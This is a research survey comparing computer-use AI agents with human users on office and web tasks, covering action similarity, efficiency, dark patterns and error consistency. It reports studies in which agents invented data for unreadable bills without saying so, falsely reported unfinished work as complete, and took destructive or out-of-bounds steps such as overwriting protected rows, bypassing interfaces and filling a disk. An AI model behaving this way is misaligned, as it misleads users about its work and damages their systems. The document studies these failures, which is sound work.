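- **Methods:** editing the June total in a spreadsheet.
- **Goals:** completing the sales table.

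Fixed rules assign the operations and functions, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 assigns most of the remaining labels. Its method labels matched a human annotator's on about 80% of actions in a test set. Most mismatches came from disagreement about where one method ended and the next began.

The researchers then calculated three kinds of similarity. Sequence similarity measures how closely two recordings match in having the same labels in the same order. An algorithm aligns the two sequences, leaving gaps where needed, and the score is the share of positions where the labels match.

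Pattern similarity ignores the overall order and compares how often single labels, pairs and triples occur. Suppose a person's operations are point, click, point, click, keypress, and an agent's are click, keypress, click, keypress. The person has two points, two clicks and one keypress, and the agent has no points, two clicks and two keypresses. The cosine similarity multiplies the matching counts, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists of counts, treated as vectors:

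(2×0 + 2×2 + 1×2) / (√9 × √8) ≈ 0.71

For pairs of operations, the same calculation gives only 0.37, because "click, keypress" is the only pair the two share. MAP combines the scores for singles, pairs and triples, giving longer patterns more weight, and expresses the result on a scale up to 100.

Effort similarity compares how many actions and how much time two users spent under each label. For a label on which they spent *a*₁ and *a*₂ actions and *t*₁ and *t*₂ units of time, the difference is:

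(1 + ln²((*a*₁+1)/(*a*₂+1))) × (1 + ln²((*t*₁+1)/(*t*₂+1)))

The similarity is 100 × e^(−*D*/100), where *D* is the sum of the differences for all labels. Each label adds at least 1 to *D*, so even two identical recordings score less than 100, and with ten labels they score about 90. Effort scores are therefore better for comparing groups at one level than for comparing levels.

The pattern similarities changed a great deal between levels:

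| Level | Among sighted people | Sighted people and Sonnet | Among blind people | Blind people and keyboard-only Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 | 93.8 | 88.7 |
| Functions and consequences (two versions) | 72.1 and 61.1 | 51.1 and 41.5 | 76.9 and 58.8 | 57.8 and 44.2 |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 70.7 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 70.6 |

Sighted people were much more similar to one another than to Sonnet in their raw operations, but only slightly more similar in their methods. Opening things made up 38.4% of the people's methods and 36.8% of Sonnet's, and editing made up 17.7% and 18.4%.

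The scores differ too little between pairs of groups to show that the agent works like a person and differs only in how it uses the mouse and keyboard. At the level of methods, nearly every pair scored about 70, including sighted people with blind people (72.5) and sighted people with the keyboard-only agent (72.2). The tasks themselves probably account for much of this, since anyone who has to change the title of a Word document will open the document and edit the title.

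The method labels also don't distinguish corrections and retries, the behaviour that matters most for comparing errors. MAP instructs the labelling model not to start a new method for a correction or a retry, and to give recovery actions the label of the procedure they support. If one user edits a title in three actions and another spends thirty actions undoing mistakes in it, both recordings can contain the single method "edit title". Methods can therefore be very similar even when success differs greatly. The keyboard-only agent failed 35 of the full set of 60 tasks, yet its methods were about as similar to blind people's as blind people's were to each other.

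Some of the extra work appears in the effort scores. At the level of methods, effort similarity was 78.1 among sighted people and 68.5 between sighted people and Sonnet, a larger gap than for pattern similarity.

The low score for operations should also be interpreted with caution, because sighted people mix mouse and keyboard in characteristic ways, and an agent with a different mix will score low even if every action is sensible. When all users are limited to the keyboard, the difference shrinks. The keyboard-only agent scored 88.7 when compared with blind people, though a high score was almost guaranteed because MAP has only two labels for keyboard operations.

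*Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the keys that people and an agent pressed in terminal programs, which show text and take most of their commands from the keyboard. The researchers gave 84 tasks to six people with more than five years of programming experience and to an agent based on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They scored the similarity of two key sequences from 0 to 100, based on how much of one would have to change to turn it into the other. The median score was 28.6 between two people and 34.1 between a person and the agent, so by this measure the agent differed from people no more than they differed from each other.

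### Fewer corrections and less help-seeking

In the MAP analysis, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that agents make fewer corrections than people, seek help less, and show less recovery behaviour. The evidence is clearest for help-seeking. Nine of the 22 goals the researchers observed among blind participants involved looking for help, for instance from online resources or a screen reader assistant. Agents often left out such goals and others that were not strictly part of the task, such as closing extra windows.

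The researchers also counted distinct goals and found 86 among sighted people and 45 for Sonnet with mouse and keyboard. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets eight people against one agent, and eight people will have more distinct goals than one even if each behaves much like the agent. The average number of goals per recording is a fairer measure, and it differed less, at about 1.5 for people and 1.17 for the keyboard-only agent.

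Seeking less help does not make an agent resemble either a novice or an expert. Brodbeck and colleagues found that ordinary office workers also need help with some of their errors, and the people in these recordings were experienced too. An agent that never looks for help differs from both groups. It may not need help with the shortcuts of a common program, but it also failed tasks on which a short web search could have shown where a menu was.

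The MAP analysis gives no figure for corrections, but Hu and colleagues report one from terminal programs. Keys that delete something made up 8.2% of people's input and 0.9% of the agent's. Keys that move the cursor or selection made up 42.4% of people's input and 14.2% of the agent's. The agent mostly typed text and commands, which made up 73.6% of its keys and 42.6% of people's.

The agent may have deleted less because it left its errors uncorrected, or because it made fewer of the errors that people fix with the delete key. The second explanation is more plausible for typing, because an agent sends a whole string of characters to the program and can't hit the wrong key by accident. In this study, the agent also succeeded in 82.9% of its runs, compared with 76.4% of people's first attempts, so its few deletions did not reflect generally poor work.

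A low number of corrections is therefore evidence of poor recovery only if the recording also contains errors that needed correcting. The Windows recordings of the keyboard-only agent do contain such errors. The researchers saw it send commands to the wrong program and replay long sequences afterwards. The evidence is more mixed for Sonnet with mouse and keyboard, which checked content more often than sighted people did but still left out the final "Save" on some tasks.

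### Wasted steps

An agent can also finish a task correctly but take many unnecessary steps. To measure this, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) compares published trajectories of 16 agents with the shortest practical route for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Two computer science graduate students worked out the routes, largely from the forum answers and help pages on which the tasks were based, and tested them in the benchmark's virtual machine. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

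Their efficiency score multiplies success by the share of steps that were necessary. If the shortest route has 6 steps and the agent succeeds in 12, the task counts as 0.5. A failed task counts as zero. The agent with the highest score was Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5, which completed 41.4% of the tasks and had an efficiency score of 28.2%. Dividing the two gives its average efficiency on the tasks it completed:

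28.2 / 41.4 ≈ 68%

The same agent scored 17.4% on a stricter version of the score. This version counts several actions as one step if a user could perform them all from the same view of the screen, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter. Much of the drop comes from the design of the harness, since an agent that takes a new screenshot after every action will score badly even if it makes no errors.

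The waste took a lot of time. One agent needed 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the researchers expected to take a typical user less than 30 seconds. In a sample of 37 tasks, Agent S2 spent between 75% and 94% of its time generating plans and reviewing its own actions, depending on the program. An agent's slowness is therefore poor evidence that it is struggling with the software.

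The shortest routes are also a demanding standard, because they are not recordings of ordinary users. Even experienced people differ a lot in how directly they work. Two sighted participants completed the frying-pan task, but one typed a precise search and finished in 40 actions, while the other browsed and scrolled and took 291.

In the Windows recordings, Sonnet used 105 actions per task, about 1.4 times the 73 that sighted people used. It used fewer mouse actions (38 versus 52) but more keyboard actions (67 versus 21), partly because it typed out long web addresses and other text that people usually copied and pasted. This is inefficient, but it doesn't look like a beginner hunting through menus. Experienced people also keep using slow methods that work, so extra steps suggest inexperience mainly when they undo errors or repeat actions that have no effect.

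### Newer agents and less experienced people

The models in these recordings are old by the standards of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of the tasks on OSWorld, far fewer than the leading agents of summer 2026 did. A current agent would very likely do better on the 60 Windows tasks too, and some of the failures may have disappeared.

Similar failures persist in stronger agents on longer tasks. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, Apple and Android devices and the web. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average success rate of 68.5% across platforms, compared with 77.3% for people. The researchers describe these people as having basic software skills and no previous exposure to the tasks, so they are less clearly expert than the participants in the Windows recordings, but not necessarily beginners. The study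 does not break down their errors.

The agents' most frequent errors included clicking a control next to the right one, missing a confirmation step, and leaving a result unsaved even though the screen looked correct. Failing to click "Save" is therefore not limited to one older model. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel program, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required trip was missing.

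Agents also lost information they had copied from one program before they could use it in another. This resembles human forgetfulness, but the test set-up may have contributed. By default, the harness gave the model only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. These tasks took people about 68 steps on average, so a figure from an early document could drop out of the agent's input long before the agent needed it. A person who forgot the figure could usually remember roughly where it had been and go back to look.

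## Guessing, inventing results and failing to ask

A user who is missing a figure can look for it again, ask someone, report that it is missing, or make one up. This choice depends more on judgement than on knowing the software. It also affects whoever receives the work, because an invented figure looks just like a correct one. Agents often guess or invent figures, but so do some people. Only a comparison on the same tasks can show whether agents do it more.

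### Invented figures for unread bills

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. For each task, they hired three people through the freelance platform Upwork, choosing them for relevant education and current professional experience. The 48 human recordings therefore show qualified workers, not novices. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of the open-source OpenHands) each attempted every task, producing 64 more recordings.

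The researchers divided each recording into steps, such as cleaning the data or making the slides, and matched the steps between recordings. People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order, but carried them out differently. Agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and logos, while people worked in Excel, PowerPoint and other visual tools. When the researchers compared finer steps, agents matched people who also wrote code on 34.9% of them, and other people on 7.1%.

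Despite the similar steps, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the human workers'. One task, trivial for people, was to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that failed to extract the figures made up plausible ones and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem, even in its reasoning. In another task, an agent had trouble reading annual reports that the user had supplied as PDFs, so it used different files it found on the web.

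Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to invent results if it rewards them for producing an output without checking how they got it. In a follow-up, they gave the agent a description of how a person had done the task, and it opened the bills one by one and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. This suggests that the agent could read the bills with a better procedure and did not have to invent anything, although this was a single task.

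A person who made up the figures would probably know they lacked the answer and be hiding it. The agent's written reasoning gave no sign that it knew this, but that reasoning may be incomplete. The gap in success rates covers every kind of failure, so it doesn't show how often either group invents results. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, so the human results don't reflect human work alone.

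### Carrying on when the task makes no sense

Sometimes an agent should stop. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term "blind goal-directedness" for pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop, 30 for each of three patterns. The rates below are averages over nine models.

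| Pattern | Example | What agents did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Post the contents of a text file as a comment on someone's page | Posted it, although it was a death threat | 81.1% |
| Guessing when the task is ambiguous | Run the script that tidies a folder, where there are two scripts | Often chose one by its name without reading it, and it deleted all the files | 74.0% |
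| Pursuing a contradictory or impossible goal | Reserve 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk | Tried anyway, sometimes with commands that left the machine unable to start | 87.4% |

An AI judge read each agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had succeeded. In a sample of 48 trajectories, its verdicts matched human annotators' 93.75% of the time. On average, the models set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and did it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, at 95.5%. Adding an instruction to reflect before each step lowered the 80.8% average to 61.4%.

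These rates are a poor guide to ordinary office work, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. The agents' reasoning is more informative. One task asks the agent to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, even though that gives every user of the computer full access. A beginner who did this might not know what the number means, which would be a knowledge error. OpenAI's o4-mini did it after writing that 777 was insecure and that 700, which admits only the owner, would be safer, so it failed to act on knowledge it had.

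Claude Sonnet 4 behaved a little differently in the disk task. It noted that the request was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked for it. A junior employee afraid to contradict a manager might do the same. BLIND-ACT has no human control group, so neither behaviour can yet be called non-human.

The nine models are now old, but newer ones may have the same problem. *SEAM* (2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, on tasks involving a webmail program and a service website. It concludes that computer-use agents know about a harm and cause it anyway. That conclusion is about the agents as a group, and individual models may differ a great deal, as they did in BLIND-ACT.

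### Guessing instead of asking

In BLIND-ACT, the evidence of a problem is usually in one file or in the instruction itself, but in the much longer workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, it may be in a chat message that arrives an hour into the work. The failure analysis for *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents failed because they lost track of conditions in the instruction, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, or submitted work without checking it. They rarely failed because they couldn't click or write code.

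In one workflow, the agent enters approved purchases in a spreadsheet. While it is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the supplier conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. In another workflow, an application lacks financial evidence. Some weaker agents submitted it incomplete, although they could have asked the simulated user for the missing documents.

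Agents also did little to repair their errors. Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity, although the models in this analysis completed at most 14.0% of the workflows. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem but did not change its plan.

When agents got stuck, they often used workarounds that most beginners would not have found. In about a third of 216 trajectories by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by extracting a web application's internal data. Other workarounds were cruder. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio files after noticing that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, and the disk filled up.

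Two people completed each workflow to confirm that it was solvable, but the failure analysis covers only agents, so it can't show how often an office worker would miss the same chat message. People do miss messages too. There is some evidence that people and agents keep track of instructions differently. In the workflow study, Wang and colleagues found that the professionals often reread the instructions during long tasks, unlike the agents. They suggest that people may do this because they remember less, but it also helps them avoid false assumptions.

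In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people submitted their own tasks, watched two anonymous agents attempt each one, and chose the better agent. The instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out something the agent needed, such as the location of a file. Every agent could ask the user questions, but those that worked only through the graphical interface typically acted on guesses instead, and one wrong guess led to others. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator, however, used questions effectively.

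Across 2,201 votes, agents won more often when they asked one or two questions than when they asked none or many. This is only a correlation, and better agents may simply be better at judging when to ask. Still, models differ in how often they ask, so failing to ask is not a fixed property of computer-use agents.

These results can't be compared directly with the study of German office workers, because it counted the help workers got from colleagues and manuals after an error, while the Arena recorded questions that could prevent one. An agent's opportunity to ask also depends on its harness, whereas a person can usually call a colleague whatever software they are using.

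### Reporting unfinished work as done

An agent that has guessed can still warn the user, but many do not. In the office test by Artificial Analysis, most finished attempts that lost points ended with an unqualified report that the work was done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls a claim of completion a "false success" if the state of the software contradicts it. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false successes made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps. Some agents had read the data but changed nothing. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

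Agents that declare completion less often are not necessarily more reliable when they do. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99% to 100% of the altered runs, and between 54% and 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those declared complete had failed.

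Some of these false reports are understandable. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged confirmation, and stopped without checking the order's status. A shopper who saw that confirmation would probably have stopped too.

An agent may also do the work incorrectly and report success, with nothing in its record to contradict the report. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents on tasks across several devices, found that in 40.9% to 58.0% of false reports of completion, depending on the agent, the required file or record existed but had the wrong contents or settings. People make the same kind of false report when they hand in a wrong sum they believe is right.

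That explanation doesn't work when an agent's own record contradicts its report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents given a set of files to review left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review despite the agent's own record or did not disclose the gap. A person who signs off on a document without opening it is usually bluffing or being careless.

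*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents in simulated physical environments and found that some reported success after making no progress at all. These agents may have misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success as a default way to end the attempt. The test could not distinguish between the two.

Reports by coding agents show a more familiar kind of overconfidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined as overstatements of success. Some of them treated a limited check as proof that everything worked, an error that human programmers also make. One agent promised that a program would start without hanging, although its test had not run the program's actual services.

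Recent models still make false reports, though the rate depends heavily on the task. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), models controlled a robot by writing code. OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15.0%), and Claude Opus did so in 13 of 38 (34.2%) or 11 of 41 (26.8%), depending on the harness. The samples are small. The rates also can't be compared directly with the office results, because a dropped object may be clearer evidence of failure than a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

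Users also encounter the problem outside benchmarks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' accounts of failures and found that 679 of them, or 10.3%, involved an agent misstating what it had done. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. As with Norman's collected slips, this share does not show how common the error is.

All these figures describe agents, so we can't conclude from them that false reports of completion are peculiar to agents. We would need matching figures for people who do the same work and report on it.

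### The same misleading websites for people and agents

Researchers have directly compared agents and people on websites with dark patterns, designs meant to lead users into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, a shop may add a protection plan to every order unless the customer unticks a box. Avoiding this takes little technical skill, but the user has to notice the box and decide they don't want the plan.

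*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) inserted such designs into 55 real shopping, travel and media websites and tested five agents and 29 people on them. The people were experienced users with a median age of 25, and all of them shopped online at least once a week. Most of them believed that the designs belonged to the websites. The people avoided 67.5% of the designs they encountered, while the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

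People and agents also had trouble with the same designs. Both usually saw through obvious pressure, such as a button that made refusing an offer sound shameful, but did badly when the site hid information, selected an option in advance or used confusing wording. People avoided preselected options 44.1% of the time, and the agents' rates ranged from 13.3% to 36.7%. The study found no significant overall difference between people and agents, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

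Some of the agents' errors depended on how the harness presented the page. The two agents that received only screenshots avoided 65.5% of pop-up advertisements. Agents that also received a list of the page's elements avoided at least 93.1%, probably because the list included close buttons that were hard to see. The list hurt performance on advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, since it could include the button but omit the small "Advertisement" label above it. The screenshot-only agents avoided 83.9% of these, compared with 45.2% to 69.0% for the others and 60.0% for people.

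A second comparison, *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), tested misleading designs in 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the artificial sites, the designs worked on people 31.0% of the time and on agents 59.6% to 78.5% of the time. When the researchers removed the designs, the agents completed nearly all the tasks, so they could operate the sites. The human figure is an average that does not separate beginners from experienced users.

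Both studies tested GPT-5, so its results can be compared directly:

| How often the design worked | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All designs, SusBench | 32.5% | 31.7% |
| All designs, DECEPTICON's artificial sites | 31.0% | 70.8% |
| False signs of popularity, SusBench | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| False signs of popularity, DECEPTICON's artificial sites | 17.7% | 88.6% |

People did about equally well overall in the two studies, but GPT-5 did far worse in DECEPTICON. Part of the difference may come from how Cuvin and colleagues built the artificial sites. They had an agent attempt each task and used the result to make the misleading design harder to avoid, which probably favoured designs that work on agents. But on the copies of real websites, the designs still worked on agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for people, so this can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 also ran in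 a different harness in each study. Agents can therefore be about as easy to mislead as experienced young shoppers on one set of pages and much easier on another.

Similar failure rates can also have different causes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 tasks to six agents and 22 people, nearly all with a university degree. Both groups struggled with harmful default settings, trick questions and hidden information. In interviews, people said they had skimmed the page for anything that stood out, or had accepted a demand as normal because other websites make it too. Two agents noted that a box for sharing personal information was already ticked and left it that way, since the task did not require changing it. Neither kind of explanation is fully reliable, because people may not know why they acted and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what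 produced its action.

The groups differed more clearly when a shop secretly added an extra item to the cart. Of the roughly ten people who did this task alone, 70% noticed the item and removed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed the item but went on to the checkout. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents lack people's ability to correct such a deviation as it happens. But only four of the six agents failed the task. Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, both built specifically to operate computers, avoided the trap.

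## Whether people and agents find the same tasks hard

In *SusBench*, experienced online shoppers and agents avoided about the same share of misleading designs. Similar rates don't show whether both groups fail on the same items. If they do, people's sense of what is difficult is a fair guide to an agent's mistakes. Otherwise, someone who gives an agent only the work people find easy may be giving it the tasks it handles worst.

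### Measuring whether two users fail on the same tasks

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between raters, to compare the errors of people and image-recognition programs. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the observed agreement, the share of tasks on which two users either both succeed or both fail. This share can be high by chance alone. Two users who each solve 95% of tasks agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never fail the same one.

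Kappa corrects for the agreement to expect from two unrelated users with the same success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As an invented example, suppose a person solves 72% of 200 office tasks and an agent solves 83%. The chance agreement is 0.72 × 0.83 + 0.28 × 0.17 ≈ 0.645. Their results overlap like this:

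| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person succeeds | 125 | 19 |
| Person fails | 41 | 15 |

They have the same outcome on 125 + 15 = 140 tasks, so the observed agreement is 0.70, and kappa is:

(0.70 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.645) ≈ 0.15

The 70% agreement overstates how much the two users' failures overlap, because they share only 15, and two unrelated users with these success rates would share nine or ten.

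A negative kappa would mean that the two users tend to fail on different tasks. Kappa cannot reach 1 here because the success rates differ. Even if the person had failed every task that the agent failed, kappa would be only 0.69.

Small task sets also make kappa unreliable. On 200 tasks, two unrelated users with these success rates would have a kappa between about −0.13 and 0.13 in 95% of cases, so 0.15 is only just outside the range expected by chance. On 60 tasks, the range widens to about ±0.24.

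Tasks that are too easy for one side also limit how high kappa can be. In the Windows recordings by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, sighted people failed 4 of 480 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 13 of 60. At those rates, kappa could not exceed about 0.06, even if every human failure was on a task that Sonnet also failed. A useful comparison needs tasks that people and agents both fail fairly often.

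A high kappa would not prove that an agent works like a person. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. They consider similar errors necessary for a similar strategy, but not sufficient. Kappa also doesn't measure how the person or agent failed. If a person cannot find a menu and an agent forgets to save, both count only as having failed the task.

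The kappa between an agent and a person should be compared with the kappa between two people on the same tasks, because people also differ in which tasks they fail. One office worker may never have made a chart, while another has trouble with mail merge. If two people typically reach 0.2, an agent at 0.15 resembles a person almost as much as another person does. If they typically reach 0.6, an agent at 0.15 fails in quite a different pattern from people. To find out whether agents resemble beginners, researchers would need to know the kappa between beginners.

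### What happened in image recognition

Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and convolutional neural networks, then the standard type of image classifier, sorted the same pictures into 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and they agreed with each other well beyond chance about which pictures were hard. But on line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the agreement between people and networks was close to zero. The networks agreed with each other even more than people did.

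Some newer models come much closer to people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, using published answers from ten people. It used the average kappa between those ten people as the human ceiling. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these matched the ceiling, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median for the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling.

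Accuracy poorly predicted how human-like a model's errors were, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Similarity to people also depended on the task. Athreya and Malladi ranked the models by this similarity on four visual tasks, and the correlations between those rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, got a less favourable result with photographs that had been blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. None of their models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. The two studies used different pictures and models, so they don't contradict each other. People also agreed much less with each other once the distortion was so strong that they were guessing. The human ceiling therefore depends on how hard the items are, and a ceiling measured on one set of tasks cannot be used for another.

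### The closest result for computer tasks

No known study reports error consistency between people and agents on computer tasks. Task-by-task results are available for *OSWorld 2.0*, but they cover only eight subjects, all of which appear to be AI agents.

The closest evidence comes from the 84 terminal-program tasks that Hu and colleagues gave to six experienced programmers and an agent. The programmers and the agent had similar overall success rates, but the rank correlation between their success rates on individual tasks was only 0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.57). The agent did well and people did badly on five tasks, and the reverse was true on six.

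Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other combinations of model and screen format. The agent's success did not correlate significantly with people's in any of them, although all five versions, including the original, tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. All five used models from the same company, DeepSeek, so this similarity may not extend to agents in general.

The low correlation is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks. With six people and three agent runs per task, the success rates are coarse and depend a good deal on luck, which tends to push a correlation towards zero. Hu and colleagues also don't report how well some people's results predict other people's. Individual success rates ranged from 61.9% to 86.9%, so people may have differed considerably in which tasks they failed. Anonymised recordings of all the runs are public, so other researchers could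 calculate kappa between people and between people and agents.

Tasks that took experienced people more effort also tended to take this agent more effort, but people and the agent matched much less closely in which tasks they failed. The number of keystrokes people needed for a task had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the number the agent needed. Part of this is trivial, because a long text takes many keystrokes whoever types it, but the correlation was still 0.48 for keys that don't enter text, such as arrows and Enter. The time people took also correlated with the amount of reasoning the agent generated (0.62).

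### Easy questions that models get wrong

People and models may also differ in the kinds of work they find hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

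Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers removed unclear questions and those that fewer than three of the four people solved, which left 136. They then tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on these questions, also without tools.

People were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and most accurate on vision (84%). The order was reversed for the models, whose accuracy ranged from 98% on mathematics and rule-following down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest skills for people.

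The percentages for people and models come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. But this difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the five models the researchers used while writing the questions showed the same reversed order across all 315 questions.

The selection of questions is a more serious problem. A question could be included only if at least one of those five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Strong models rarely fail at simple mathematics, so the questions selected in that category may be unusually fiddly ones on which people easily slip. Some human errors fit this explanation. Asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people left out a letter or added one. At work, most people would use a search function or a calculator for such tasks.

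The results for individual questions don't show a clear reversal. Models scored 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on questions that three had solved. With so few people, a single wrong answer may be bad luck, so the two groups of questions may be about equally hard for people.

Models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. Each question had three close variants. In one set of four about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version but rarely failed on the other three. Like the older image classifiers, these models seem to share some weaknesses that people don't have.

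These were chat questions with a single answer and involved no clicking, saving or searching through menus. But an agent has to interpret an image at almost every step, and Artificial Analysis found that misreading the screen was the main source of errors among strong agents in office software. An agent may therefore write a nested formula that a beginner would find daunting, then misread a chart legend that the beginner would understand at a glance.

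### The same work on different devices

In their cross-platform study, Shen and colleagues suggest that people cope well with small layout changes, dialog boxes and unsaved work but are slow at repetitive data entry, while agents struggle with dense screens and with remembering information over many steps. They give no data for this comparison, though their main results include success rates for each platform, based on 48 tasks each.

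| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |

People did slightly better on macOS than on Linux, while all three agents did far better on Linux. The human rates differ by only about seven percentage points, or three to four tasks out of 48, which is too small a gap to conclude that the order of difficulty is reversed. The human rates are also similar partly because the researchers revised tasks to make the expected number of human steps more comparable between platforms.

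Gemini 4 Argon solved 95.8% of the Linux tasks but only 18.8% of the iOS tasks, although the designers tried to make the two sets about equally hard for people. Agents may have had more practice on Linux, where OSWorld and many similar test environments run. The iOS tasks also involve touch gestures and controls such as picker wheels, and the harness carries out actions differently on each platform. These scores therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

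### Interfaces designed for people

If an interface that suits people is hard for agents, changing it should help agents even though the task stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*. They began with usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten widely used rules for interface design, which include keeping users informed about what the system is doing and making mistakes easy to undo.

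Liu and colleagues argue that some designs that follow these rules can still be hard for agents. A message that appears only while the pointer hovers over a button may be missing from the agent's screenshot. An unlabeled icon that is clear to a person may be ambiguous to an agent. A reader may swipe to turn a page because the gesture resembles turning a page in a paper book, but an agent may not make that connection.

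The researchers built pairs of interfaces with the same functions, including a simple word processor. The baseline version followed Nielsen's rules, and the revised version added one or more of four changes:

- **Visible states:** important information stays on the screen and is easy to see. One revised version simply has larger buttons.
- **Stable layout:** controls keep their place, appearance and meaning. In one case, explicit controls for rotating and moving an image replace dragging.
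- **Step-by-step controls:** each stage has a clear way to go forward, go back or recover from an error.
- **Usable instructions:** the program offers procedures that an agent can find and follow directly.

Three agents attempted tasks on both versions, with at most 30 steps per attempt. Two used small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenCUA-7B. The third, Agent-S3, used GPT-5.4-Mini to plan and a small model to locate targets. The table shows their success rates before and after each change.

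| Change | Qwen3-VL | OpenCUA | Agent-S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible states | 13% → 31% | 12% → 32% | 26% → 49% |
| Stable layout | 26% → 38% | 13% → 23% | 18% → 45% |
| Step-by-step controls | 10% → 30% | 15% → 35% | 20% → 40% |
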